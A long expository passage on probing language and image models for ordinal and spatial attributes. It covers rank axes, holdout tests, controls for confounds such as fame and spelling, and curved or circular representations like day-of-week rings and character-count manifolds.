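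Pairs of opposite prompts usually do better than single prompts, with crowds as the main exception. Crowds may be an exception because the low end of the scale is hard to describe. Even the least crowded picture in UCF-QNRF shows 49 people. The search also covered five times as many single prompts as pairs, which gave single prompts more chances to score well.

One suspected cause of the shortfall is the *modality gap*. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, so an image lies some distance from its own caption. Subtracting one prompt's embedding from the other's cancels any constant shift between the two regions. Since the opposite-prompt axes still fall well short of the labelled ones, the direction from "young" to "old" must differ between texts and images.

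Before these tests, researchers had tried to improve the prompts by training them. *OrdinalCLIP* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced hand-written prompts with learned ones, giving each rank its own embedding and tying neighbouring ranks together. *Learning-to-Rank Meets Language* (2023) found some ordinal information in CLIP's ordinary rank prompts and trained an extra module to strengthen it. Both methods require labels, and with labels a plain regression on image embeddings may do as well. In Sonthalia and colleagues' comparison, the average error on Adience is 0.47 age groups for OrdinalCLIP and 0.48 for linear regression. For predicting decades, the errors are 0.67 and 0.64. The two methods used different encoders, so the comparison doesn't show which is better in general.

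### Asking a multimodal language model

A *multimodal language model* processes vectors computed from an image together with the tokens of a text prompt. *Zero-Shot Rankability*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested whether text alone gives better rank axes in these models than in CLIP-type models. On average, the text axes reached 90% of the performance of an axis fitted to labelled data, compared with 61% for CLIP-type models. The CLIP figure is close to Sonthalia and colleagues' results, where text axes average 66% of the supervised score if we leave out head pose and take the better text method for each collection.

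For images, *Zero-Shot Rankability* names the attributes age, crowding, photo quality and recency. It doesn't name head pose, where text worked worst for CLIP on two of the three angles. The study also reports that the method works for audio.

It attributes the improvement partly to *conditional embeddings*. CLIP computes the same vector for a photograph regardless of the question, whereas a multimodal model's hidden state depends on the prompt and can emphasise age if the prompt asks about age. The result therefore shows only what the model can do when asked about the attribute. The same limit applies to probes on a full sentence instead of a county's bare name. The user also has to process the whole collection again for each new attribute. Fioresi and colleagues avoid this reprocessing for CLIP with a small network that transforms stored image embeddings according to a text prompt.

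The other explanation is a smaller modality gap. *Guiding Cross-Modal Representations with MLLM Priors via Preference Alignment* likewise found a substantial gap in CLIP and strong alignment between images and text in multimodal models not trained for retrieval. But according to *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025), asking LLaVA-NeXT to summarise each input in one word reduces the gap, while the gap remains when Qwen2-VL is given the same prompt. A text axis that works in one multimodal model may therefore fail in another.

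### When the answer is worse than the probe

Multimodal models can also answer the question directly, but their answers are often much less accurate than a probe's. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers, which had to be a digit, on Adience's age groups, the decades of historical photographs, ratings of beauty, and five grades of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

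Li and colleagues fitted linear probes at three sites: the average over the image's tokens with a neutral prompt, the last token before the answer with the same prompt, and that last token with a detailed prompt describing the task and the scale. For Gemma-4, the three sites gave Spearman correlations of 0.887, 0.893 and 0.929 on age and 0.430, 0.551 and 0.773 on decades. The best score in the study was 0.938, for Qwen3-VL on age. That model's scores rose from 0.68 at layer 2 to 0.94 at layer 20 of 36 and then levelled off, much like the curves for place names in text-only models. All the peak scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues chose the best layer by its score on the test images.

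The retinopathy scores warrant more caution. About 73% of the photographs show healthy eyes, and with so many ties no continuous score can exceed a Spearman correlation of 0.77. A probe that perfectly separated healthy eyes from diseased ones but ordered the diseased eyes at random would get about 0.755. With the detailed prompt, the three models peak between 0.756 and 0.758, so these scores are hardly evidence of an order among the grades of disease. The scores are already about 0.75 at layer 2, although with the neutral prompt the last token did not exceed 0.365 at any layer. The detailed prompt is the same for every photograph, so it can't reveal the grade. Such accurate detection of disease after two layers would be remarkable, and someone should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

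The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for Gemma-4.

| Attribute | Answer to a bare question | Answer to the detailed prompt | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 57.1% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| Retinopathy grade | 13.7% | 82.8% | 90.5% |
| Decade | 24.5% | 29.2% | 70.1% |
| Beauty | 21.4% | 34.8% | 68.0% |

Probes beat all four models' answers to bare questions, by 16 to 77 percentage points. The largest gap is Gemma-4's on retinopathy, and the detailed prompt reduces it by 69 points. Always answering "healthy" would have been right 73% of the time, so Gemma-4 probably did badly on the bare question mainly because it used the scale wrongly. The results for decades are better evidence of a mismatch, because the detailed prompt barely helps there.

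However, accuracy is a poor measure of order, because a model that dated every photograph one decade too late would score zero despite ordering the decades correctly. The probes also had the advantage of labelled examples, as in Yuchi and colleagues' tests on numbers. Rank correlations for the answers would make the comparison fairer.

Li and colleagues blame the last step of the model, which scores each possible next token by the dot product of the hidden state with that token's output vector. Only about 1% of the squared length of the probe's direction lies in the space spanned by the digits' output vectors. But that space has at most five or eight dimensions out of several thousand, so a random direction would have only 0.1% to 0.3% of its squared length there in the three models whose dimensions they list. The probe's direction therefore overlaps with the digits' space three to nine times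 as much as expected by chance, and the low percentage alone doesn't show that the last step blocks the information.

A small trained module that reads hidden states from six layers and adjusts only the scores of the digits raised Gemma-4's accuracy on decades to 73.3%, without changing the model's own weights. The module, like the probe, learned from labelled photographs, so this result shows that the hidden states contain enough information for a good answer, but it doesn't explain why the model fails to give one by itself.

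## What a successful probe does not show

Studies of linear orderings usually argue in three steps:

1. A rank axis puts held-out entities in nearly the right order.
2. So the embeddings contain that order.
3. So the model represents the attribute as a direction.

The second statement follows from the first if the entities were properly held out, but it is weaker than it sounds. Pranjal Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?* that an embedding can't contain more information about an attribute than the input did. The hidden state for "Iowa's Dallas County" may just pass on the word "Iowa". The third statement doesn't follow from the second, because embeddings without any direction for the attribute can produce the same score.

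### A map made of country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark describe one such case themselves. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country but no direction for latitude. Norwegian cities have the embedding (1, 0, 0), Italian cities (0, 1, 0) and Kenyan cities (0, 0, 1).

We fit a latitude probe to Oslo, Bergen, Rome, Milan, Nairobi and Mombasa. Its weight for each country is the average latitude of that country's two cities: 60.2 for Norway, 43.7 for Italy and −2.7 for Kenya. On three new cities, it predicts 60.2 for Trondheim (true latitude 63.4), 43.7 for Naples (40.9) and −2.7 for Kisumu (−0.1). It ranks them correctly, with an R² of 0.99. But the three countries are equally far apart in the embeddings, so nothing there puts Italy between Norway and Kenya. The probe learned that order entirely from the latitude labels, and a probe trained on telephone codes would rank the countries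 by code just as well.

The probe fails when its training data leaves out a whole country. Without Norway, it has no information about what the first coordinate means, so it places every Norwegian city at the average latitude of the four remaining cities. That average is 20.5 degrees north, well south of Rome. If the model had a real latitude direction, a probe fitted to Italian and Kenyan cities would still put Norway in the north.

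Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test, a *block holdout*, on all six of their collections. They measured *proximity error*, the share of entities whose predicted positions are closer to a place's true position than the place's own predicted position is. Zero is perfect, and random guessing gives 0.5. In a second test, they left out whole types of entity, such as natural landmarks. The table gives the errors for Llama-2-70b.

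| Collection | Block | Error with block included | Error with block left out | Error with type included | Error with type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, world | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| Places, United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| Places, New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
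| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Random guessing is a lenient baseline for the block holdouts, because a probe with no information about a block would predict the average, as in the Norwegian example. Always guessing the middle gives an error of about 0.38 for entities spread evenly along a timeline, and about 0.29 for entities spread evenly over a disc. The 0.433 for New York's missing borough is worse than this rough baseline. The other five results are clearly better, which rules out a separate, unordered label for each country, state, century, decade or year.

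Testing a probe on countries or centuries left out of its training doesn't rule out that it relies on labels they share with the training data. If the model also has directions for "Nordic" and "in Europe", a probe can learn from Sweden and Finland that "Nordic" means north, then apply this to Norway. Similarly, a probe can use the vocabulary that neighbouring centuries share. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a hierarchy of such features could explain their results. Their probe placed held-out countries in the right direction relative to the others but not at the right coordinates. They treat this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

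### Larger blocks and order within groups

Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out whole continents. Llama-2-7B's probe then had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. Its median longitude error for the Americas was 152 degrees, which puts a typical American town at about the longitude of Pakistan. That is probably close to the average of the other four continents, so this looks very much like the Norwegian example.

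The probe generalized better for time. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left each period out of training in turn. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years, compared with 183 years for GloVe vectors. Errors were much larger for the earliest and latest periods (509 and 337 years), where the probe had to extrapolate.

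These tests measure how close a probe's predicted values are to the true ones, so a probe could score badly by placing a held-out continent thousands of kilometres off, even if it kept the continent's towns in order. A rank correlation within each held-out continent would be a better test of an ordering.

Barenholtz also argues that the language models' advantage over static vectors comes mostly from sorting entities into the right country or century. Predicting each place's position as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B's probe. Within centuries, Llama-2-7B's predicted years of death correlate with the true years at only 0.12, which Barenholtz counts as no meaningful order.

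For years of death, that conclusion is too strong. Differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance, so the standard deviation within a century is only about 6% of the overall one. For any probe with an overall R² of 0.78 and errors of the same size throughout, Thorndike's formula predicts a correlation of 0.12 within centuries. A probe that read a smooth timeline with a typical error of about a century would therefore give the observed result. For places, the formula predicts correlations within countries of 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude. The observed correlations are lower, at 0.35 and 0.23, which suggests that the probe relies partly on country labels.

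The model also encodes information about location beyond country labels. Barenholtz subtracted from Llama-2-7B's hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country. Probes on the remainder could no longer locate places on a world map (R² of 0.01 or less), but they ordered places within their countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe captured this order less well because it has so little effect on the overall error. State and province labels could still produce the order within countries, just as country labels can produce order across the world.

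The distinction between labels and a map may also be less sharp. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the model stores a place as a weighted combination of nearby reference points at several scales. One reference point per country with no intermediate weights would give the Norwegian example, while many points with smoothly varying weights would be a map for most purposes.

### One direction for cities and lakes?

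A model might also have one latitude direction for cities and another for lakes, and a probe could add the two together. The holdouts by type of entity test for this, because a probe fitted without lakes should then fail on lakes. For most collections the error rose only moderately, so the directions must largely coincide. However, Gurnee and Tegmark never left out the types that make up most of a collection, such as populated places or songs, so they didn't test whether a probe fitted mainly to landmarks could rank cities.

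The error rose most for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271, but their Spearman correlation stayed high. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the errors to a shift in values, since the three types aren't spread evenly over time. If a probe fitted to songs and films dated every book 15 years too late, it would still put the books in the correct order, which is enough to support a claim about ranking.

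A probe built from country labels would still pass these holdouts, because a lake and a city in Japan can share an "in Japan" direction.

### Fame and other correlated attributes

A direction may also track a different attribute that is correlated with the intended one. For example, large towns appear in more texts than small ones, so if a model has a direction for how familiar a name is, that direction will rank towns by population reasonably well.

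*Partial correlation* estimates how much of a correlation remains after allowing for a rival attribute. If s is the score along the axis, a the attribute and f fame, it is

r(s, a given f) = (r_sa − r_sf · r_af) / √((1 − r_sf²)(1 − r_af²)),

where r_sa is the correlation between s and a, and so on. Using ranks throughout gives a partial Spearman correlation. Suppose the axis correlates at 0.6 with population and 0.8 with fame, and population and fame correlate at 0.7. The partial correlation is 0.09, so fame explains nearly everything. If the axis correlated at only 0.5 with fame, it would be 0.40. Barenholtz's correlations within countries work on the same principle, with the country as the rival attribute.

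Controlling for a rival attribute depends on measuring that attribute well. Suppose an axis tracks only fame, with a correlation of 0.8, and fame correlates at 0.75 with population. The axis then correlates at 0.6 with population. If we measure fame by page views, which correlate at 0.8 with true fame, the partial correlation between the axis and population is still 0.35, although the axis contains nothing about population beyond fame. Controlling for fame can also make an axis look less informative about population than it is, because towns are famous partly for being large, and removing fame removes some genuine information about size.

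Careful sampling can reduce the problem. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, judging fame by a rough measure based on Wikidata's numbering. This stops recent figures from dominating the dataset, but it doesn't equalise fame across decades, since the 350th most famous person to die in the 1120s is surely more obscure than the 350th from the 1990s.

### What control tasks control for

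Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, described earlier, do not guard against correlated attributes, though they are sometimes thought to. They give each word the same random label wherever it occurs. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that this makes the task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb.

Hewitt and Liang also use selectivity to design better probes. Shrinking the hidden layer of their nonlinear probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. But a probe that used only fame would still look highly selective, because random labels, like shuffled ones, are also unrelated to fame.

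A control for fame has to preserve the link between fame and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for position in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from that reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can identify positions. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and the labels. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC (pairwise accuracy) for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something besides position.

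To test whether a probe for town population is tracking fame, we can sort the towns into narrow bands by page views, shuffle the populations within each band, and refit the probe. If it does as well on the shuffled populations as on the real ones, the direction it found tracks fame.

### What the spelling gives away

The name itself can be the rival. Pranjal Garg predicted the coordinates and dates in Gurnee and Tegmark's collections from nothing but counts of the two-, three- and four-character sequences in each name, without a language model. The result is a *floor*, and the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that a probe covers is

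U = (R²_probe − R²_floor) / (1 − R²_floor).

| Collection | R² from spelling | R² from Llama-2-70b | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Places, United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Places, New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Spelling predicts the world's places slightly better than Barenholtz's averaged word vectors do, though Pranjal Garg also tried nonlinear predictors. The language model still improves a lot on spelling for five of the six collections, but it adds almost nothing for New York, where the smaller Llama-2-7b does worse than spelling (0.22). Many names in the New York collection contain a borough or a street number. Given this and the failed borough holdout, there is little reason to think the model has a map of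 the city.

Comparing separate scores for the embedding and the spelling can understate what the embedding adds, because it may have lost some spelling information while gaining other information. *Conditional probing* avoids this by fitting one probe to the rival features and another to the same features plus the embedding. The gain in R² measures what the embedding adds. This is the most flexible of the controls because the rival features can be spelling, fame, country or all three together.

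### Enough random features will do

A probe can also score highly because a network computes many different functions of its input. Each coordinate of an untrained network is some arbitrary, usually curved, function of the input. With enough such functions, a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth quantity, much as a sum of waves can approximate almost any curve. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses classical results to show that the number of random features needed for a given accuracy is finite and grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

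They contrast this with what they call a *linear world model*, in which the attributes account for most of the variation in the embeddings:

f(x) = W**z** + **μ** + **ε**.

Here f(x) is the embedding, **z** is the list of attributes, **μ** is a constant, and **ε** is a small remainder uncorrelated with the attributes. Three diagnostics distinguish the two cases.

*Reverse predictivity* swaps the roles and predicts the embedding from the attributes:

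R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W**z** − **μ**‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²,

where E means the average over entities and W and **μ** are the best-fitting values. For the five animals, an ordinary probe predicts size rank with an R² of 0.97, and size rank predicts the embeddings with an R² of 0.88. Now imagine many animals spread in the same way, with 100 extra coordinates that have nothing to do with size and vary as much as the second coordinate does. The ordinary R² stays at 0.97, but the reverse R² drops to about 0.05.

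A few attributes can never explain all of a varied embedding, so Kutluozen and colleagues also calculate a ceiling. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, largest first, then r independent attributes can explain at most

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

In the enlarged animal example, the maximum for one attribute is also about 0.05. Size therefore accounts for a small share of the variation, but nearly as much as any single attribute could.

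*Spectral concentration* measures how well the attributes line up with the main directions of variation. It is the share of variance in each of the top r principal components that the attributes predict linearly, averaged over the r components.

*Out-of-distribution generalisation* tests a probe under new conditions. For example, one can fit a direction **w** to pictures in one style, then score it by the correlation between **w** · f(x) and the attribute for pictures in another style.

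Kutluozen and colleagues tried the diagnostics in a simulation with two hidden attributes, which they passed through 256 fixed random waves and then through a small network with up to 1,024 coordinates. An ordinary probe recovered both attributes almost perfectly from the untrained network once it had about 100 coordinates, but the reverse R² was only about 0.2 at 1,024 coordinates.

They also trained the network to report the two attributes. The reverse R² was 0.99 with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 without it. The ordinary R² was 1.000 in both cases. The penalty probably matters because reading an attribute from a direction with little variance takes large weights. So two networks can organise their embeddings differently even when both are trained on the attributes themselves and have identical probe scores.

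### Pretrained image encoders on the same tests

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested real encoders on cartoon scenes of four people and two animals. The attributes were the figures' 12 position coordinates, and every scene came in two visual styles. Each cell gives the result for the pretrained encoder, then for an untrained copy.

| Encoder | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
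|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The untrained ResNet-50 predicted the positions better than the trained one, so a high probe score for that model is not evidence of learning. Training clearly added structure to the other two encoders, but the positions accounted for only about a third of the maximum variance they could. Larger DINOv3 models had higher probe scores but lower reverse R². Results were similar for photographs of celebrities, where the positions accounted for 28% to 36% of the maximum in pretrained encoders and 7% to 11% in untrained ones.

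The diagnostics can mislead in both directions. On simple pictures of a single object, an untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the pretrained one, because the object's position and colour account for most of the pixels and an untrained network preserves them. We should also expect a low score for one attribute in a general-purpose encoder. A photograph of a face varies in hundreds of ways, so age could have a clean direction and still explain little of the variance. Low reverse predictivity therefore rules out a linear world model in the strict sense defined above, but not a rank axis for age.

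For rank axes, comparison with an untrained copy of the network remains the most direct check on richness, and Sonthalia and colleagues' encoders mostly pass it. The comparison is fair only if each network gets its own ridge penalty. The untrained DINOv3's features vary much less than the trained network's, so a fixed penalty restricts its probe more. Its R² was 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with one chosen by cross-validation.

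### Reading directions and writing directions

Even when a model stores an attribute along a direction, the probe may find a different one. Nikhil Garg and colleagues distinguish a feature's *representation vector* **a**, which the model adds to the embedding in proportion to the feature, from its *probe vector* **b**, which the probe uses to recover the feature's value from the embedding.

Suppose a model writes an animal's size along (1, 0) and its danger along (0.8, 0.6). An animal with size 3 and danger 2 has the embedding

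3 · (1, 0) + 2 · (0.8, 0.6) = (4.6, 1.2).

Projecting the embedding (4.6, 1.2) onto the writing direction for size gives 4.6, which mixes in danger. To recover size alone, the probe must be at right angles to the danger direction. The vector (1, −1.33) meets this condition and gives the correct size, 4.6 − 1.33 × 1.2 ≈ 3. It points 53 degrees away from the writing direction for size.

The difference matters when editing a hidden state. Adding (1, 0) to the embedding raises size by 1 and does not change danger, while adding the probe vector raises size by 2.8 and lowers danger by 2.2.

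In general, the reading for feature i is the sum of zⱼ(**b**ᵢ · **a**ⱼ) over all features j, where zⱼ is the value of feature j. An accurate reading requires **b**ᵢ · **a**ᵢ to be close to 1 and **b**ᵢ · **a**ⱼ to be close to 0 for every other feature. Neither condition requires **b**ᵢ to point along **a**ᵢ. Nikhil Garg and colleagues prove that the two can be almost at right angles for every feature at once, even when a linear probe recovers all the features accurately. The proof starts from nearly orthogonal vectors **c**₁, …, **c**_m, **p** and **q** of length 1 and sets

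**a**ᵢ = **c**ᵢ + λ**p** and **b**ᵢ = **c**ᵢ + λ**q**.

The shared parts **p** and **q** barely interact, so the readings stay accurate. But the cosine between **a**ᵢ and **b**ᵢ is only about 1/(1 + λ²). With λ = 3 it is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. The writing directions of any two features then have a cosine of about 0.9, so even unrelated features have almost the same writing direction.

This arrangement requires long vectors. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, and the readings have an error below ε, the cosine between **a**ᵢ and **b**ᵢ is at least (1 − ε)/γ². If the lengths are close to 1, the two directions must nearly coincide. The theorem therefore shows what is possible, but does not show how far apart the directions are in trained networks.

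The direction a researcher finds depends on the method. If the other attributes are unrelated to the one being studied, the difference between the mean embeddings of the high and low groups points roughly along the writing direction. Regression corrects for the other attributes and so finds a reading direction. The difference of means could therefore be better for editing, but only a causal test can establish this.

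### Marcus and Davis on maps

Soon after Gurnee and Tegmark's paper appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted their results but rejected their interpretation. In his view, a correlation between hidden states and geography is not the same as a map. Texts about Texas mention both Dallas and Austin, and researchers had used such co-occurrences to extract rough geography in 2009 and 2017 with much simpler methods.

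Marcus quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who noticed that the paper's main figure places many North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis proposed a test: take one of these cities and ask the model how far it is from a city in the right place. If the model used the positions in the figure, its answer should be wrong by a corresponding amount. Davis was willing to bet heavily that it wouldn't be, and concluded that the model wasn't using this supposed map. For Marcus, too, a model of the world has to support further inferences, such as whether Newark lies off the coast of the United States. (Davis also objected that the probe treats longitude as a straight line.)

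Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies found fairly weak correlations. Their claim is also narrower than the one Marcus attacks, since they "conjecture, but do not show" that a causal world model builds on these representations.

The cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they look, because the figure shows the probe's predictions. A probe that minimises squared error predicts a location between two places when it can't distinguish them. For Cambridge in England and Cambridge in Massachusetts, the predicted longitude would be about 35 degrees west, in the middle of the ocean. The model may represent both possible locations without representing a city at sea. A correct answer to Davis's question could therefore mean that the model doesn't use its spatial directions, or only that the probe misread them.

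Davis is right, however, that a representation is a map only if the model uses it as one, and no score on held-out entities can show that it does. Barenholtz suggests testing cases where the facts conflict with the word associations. For instance, a prompt could describe an invented town with a Spanish name in the far north of Finland. A probe that relied on the name would put the town in Spain or Latin America. If the probe put it in the Arctic, the hidden state would at least have to combine the name with the description, which an average of fixed associations with the name alone can't do.

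## Lines, curves and circles, and why training produces them

Davis complains that the probe treats longitude as a straight line. More generally, a high Spearman correlation doesn't show that entities lie on a straight line. A projection keeps only one direction and a rank correlation ignores spacing, so the entities could be evenly spaced along a line, bunched together in places along it, or arranged on a curve that bends through several dimensions.

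### One ranking, several shapes

Suppose seven entities lie at equal steps along a half circle of radius 1. Their scores along the horizontal axis are −1, −0.87, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.87 and 1, so the ranking is perfect. But the gaps between these scores run from 0.13 at the ends to 0.5 in the middle, although neighbouring entities are all 0.52 apart. Someone who measured distances along the axis would wrongly conclude that the model places entities closer together at the ends of the scale. Seven unevenly spaced points on a straight line could have exactly the same scores, and we could distinguish the two cases only by measuring distances between the full embeddings.

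If the arc continues well past a half circle, no direction in its plane ranks all the entities correctly, because any score that rises along the arc eventually falls again. For twelve months evenly spaced around a circle, one direction can put at most seven consecutive months in order. The best Spearman correlation over the whole year is about 0.76, high enough that the circle could easily be mistaken for a fairly good line.

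*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circles of this kind for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The survey by Lee and colleagues also lists spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table.

A curve fitted through a few points may have nothing on it between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. If the ring were continuous, "late on Monday" should lie partway between Monday and Tuesday. Adding a clock time moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the hidden states also clustered at the seven days. Gupta et al. conclude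 that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

### Longitude and the globe

Longitude is circular too. Fiji and Samoa are about 10 degrees apart, but they lie on either side of the 180th meridian, so a ranking from −180 to 180 puts them at opposite ends. Latitude has no such problem. On a globe of radius 1, a place has the coordinates

(cos(lat) cos(lon), cos(lat) sin(lon), sin(lat)),

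and the last of these rises steadily from the South Pole to the North Pole. A model that stored the Earth as a globe would have a perfect rank axis for latitude and none for longitude. Feuerstein and colleagues, who rank places as well as texts by projection, likewise name the Earth's three dimensions as an added difficulty.

The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* fitted linear probes for these three coordinates to hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places. On held-out places, the predicted positions were on average 535 miles from the true ones, measured straight through the Earth. The author had first dropped about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't name their country, which probably made the task easier. Linear probes can recover both a flat map and a globe from hidden states of this kind, so recovering either one doesn't establish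 which shape the model uses, if it uses any.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare candidate shapes directly. For each shape, they calculate how far apart every two entities would be. On a straight line, the distance between values yᵢ and yⱼ is δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|. On a circle, with the year scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), which puts December close to January. They then fit a linear map from the hidden states to three dimensions that reproduces these distances as closely as possible, and measure the mismatch on held-out entities. Calendar dates formed a clear circle. Rival shapes often have similar scores, so Tiblias and colleagues add significance tests. Because the map is fitted to the shape being tested, the method is a kind of probe and has a probe's usual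 weaknesses.

### Counting characters along a curve

The clearest case of a curve that still gets an excellent linear score is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters are already on the current line.

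A linear probe predicts this count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and that six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. They also found ten features that together cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts (about 35 to 55 for one, about 45 to 65 for another), and the ranges widen as the count grows.

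To tell 41 characters from 42, a model needs some minimum distance between neighbouring counts. On a straight line with that spacing, counts 1 and 150 would be 149 steps apart, so some hidden states would have to be very long. Bending the line into a circle with the same spacing keeps all counts within about 48 steps of each other. Networks of this type also rescale their hidden states at every layer, which removes most of the differences in length that a straight line depends on. Further bends in extra dimensions pack the counts even more tightly. With these bends, position along a single direction can also increase over the whole curve, which is impossible on a flat circle.

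### Four ordinal tasks in three models

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They studied bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, the row and column of a table cell, and the magnitude of numbers (the power of ten, from 0 to 8). They fitted linear probes, averaged the hidden states for each value, and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance among the averages.

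| Attribute | Best test score, three models | Components for 90% of variance | Monotonic features among the top 20, two Gemma models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.54, 0.53, 0.57 | 1 | 4 and 5 |
| Table column | 0.98, 1.00, 0.99 | 1 | not listed |
| Indentation | 0.94, 0.95, 0.94 | 2–3 | 4 and 4 |
| Table row | 0.75, 0.82, 0.80 | 1–4 | 2 and 1 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0.54, 0.55, 0.69 | 4–5 | 0 and 0 |

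The numeric magnitude scores are R², and the others are the share of exactly correct answers, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into many components, only a few of which are active at once. A monotonic feature is one whose average activity rises or falls more or less steadily as the attribute increases.

A probe can read magnitude from the hidden states even though no single feature tracks it. Ten or twelve of the top 20 features for magnitude each peak sharply at some value, and the probe can create the order itself by weighting them, as the latitude probe did with country labels.

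The result for brackets is weaker than it looks. In Gemma-2-2B, the average hidden state for depth 0 points in a distinct direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. A single outlier is enough to put most of the variance on one component, regardless of how the other depths are ordered. An axis that separated depth 0 from the other ten depths and ordered those ten at random would have an average Spearman correlation with depth of only 0.25. The bracket probes also scored at least 99% on their training data but under 60% on new data.

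Bassi and Tomar suggest that one-dimensional curves appear when a model can work out the value from the token alone, and more complicated shapes when it has to combine information from several positions. This is hard to accept for brackets, since a bracket at depth 3 is the same character as one at depth 7. They also acknowledge that the suggestion is based on only four tasks.

### Compressed number scales

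Other studies find a number line that is in order but unevenly spaced. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models numbers close to successive powers of ten, in prompts that repeated each number after an equals sign. They projected the hidden states onto one direction and divided each gap between successive powers by the gap before it. Even spacing would give a ratio of 10, because 1,000 is ten times as far from 100 as 100 is from 10. A ratio of 1 means a logarithmic scale, and a ratio below 1 means stronger compression.

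They compared the first principal component, which is computed without the true values, with a partial least squares direction fitted to those values. As a control, they repeated the test with random letter strings that had as many tokens as the numbers.

| Model | Spearman, first component | Gap ratio | Spearman, fitted direction | Gap ratio | Spearman for letters, first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
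| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 4.65 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.93 | 0.57 |

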